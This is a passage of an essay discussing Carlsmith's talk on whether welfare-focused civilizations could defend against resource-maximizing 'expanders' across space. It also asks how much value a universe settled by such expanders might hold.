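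A society that cares about its people would also have to give up a lot to stay safe. Millidge's well-prepared defenders treat anything near a star as expendable, take many of their stars apart for fuel, and live in billions of habitats on random courses. Attackers could easily find people who wanted to stay on Earth. Their civilization could deter some attackers by keeping weapons in hidden habitats, but this would work less well against an attacker who didn't mind losses.

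The only probability estimate comes from a reader commenting on Carlsmith's talk, who puts the chance that defence has the advantage at "perhaps like 80%" and infers that unrestrained expanders would destroy about 20% of the future's value. The reader gives no argument for the 80%. The 20% also makes sense only if expanders start with very little, because strong defences would protect their territory too. If they held half of the frontier, they would keep half of the universe when defence was strong and might take all of it when defence was weak, so the expected loss could be 60%.

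The same reader mentions vacuum decay, a collapse of space that would spread at the speed of light and that no defence could stop. Physics might permit it. If a small group could trigger it, everyone's safety would depend on policing every settled system.

### What a world of pure expanders would be worth

Those losses are based on the assumption that nothing in the expanders' territory has any value. That may be too bleak if, as Carlsmith suggests, expanders would be intelligent and perhaps conscious. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would be full of experience.

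A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that the most efficient expander might be quite stupid. A superintelligence could release a simple self-copying blight in each galaxy and move on. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but expected intelligence to remain valuable wherever expanders had to compete with each other.

Other good things have a weaker connection to power. Agents that want things might feel pleasure when they get them, and cooperation might survive where it gave an advantage. Some people find beauty in whatever works well, but Carlsmith points out that missiles work well and aren't very beautiful.

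The expanders' world might at least be varied, because competing expanders would keep adapting to each other like species in an ecosystem. A universe of paperclips repels people partly because it is all the same. Carlsmith suggests that readers ask how they feel about nature today, which has both great variety and a great deal of suffering. The expanders would have wars as well.

How much a welfare civilization should be willing to sacrifice to keep stars from the expanders depends on what the expanders' stars are worth. If the two sides split the universe evenly and the expanders' half is worth nothing, the result is half as good as a universe settled entirely by Eudaimonians. If each of the expanders' stars is worth a quarter as much as a Eudaimonian one, the total rises to 62.5% of that value, and there is less reason to burn resources to keep stars away from them. If their half contains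 as much misery as the other half contains happiness, the total is zero, and it could be worth burning a star system to keep the expanders from reaching it.
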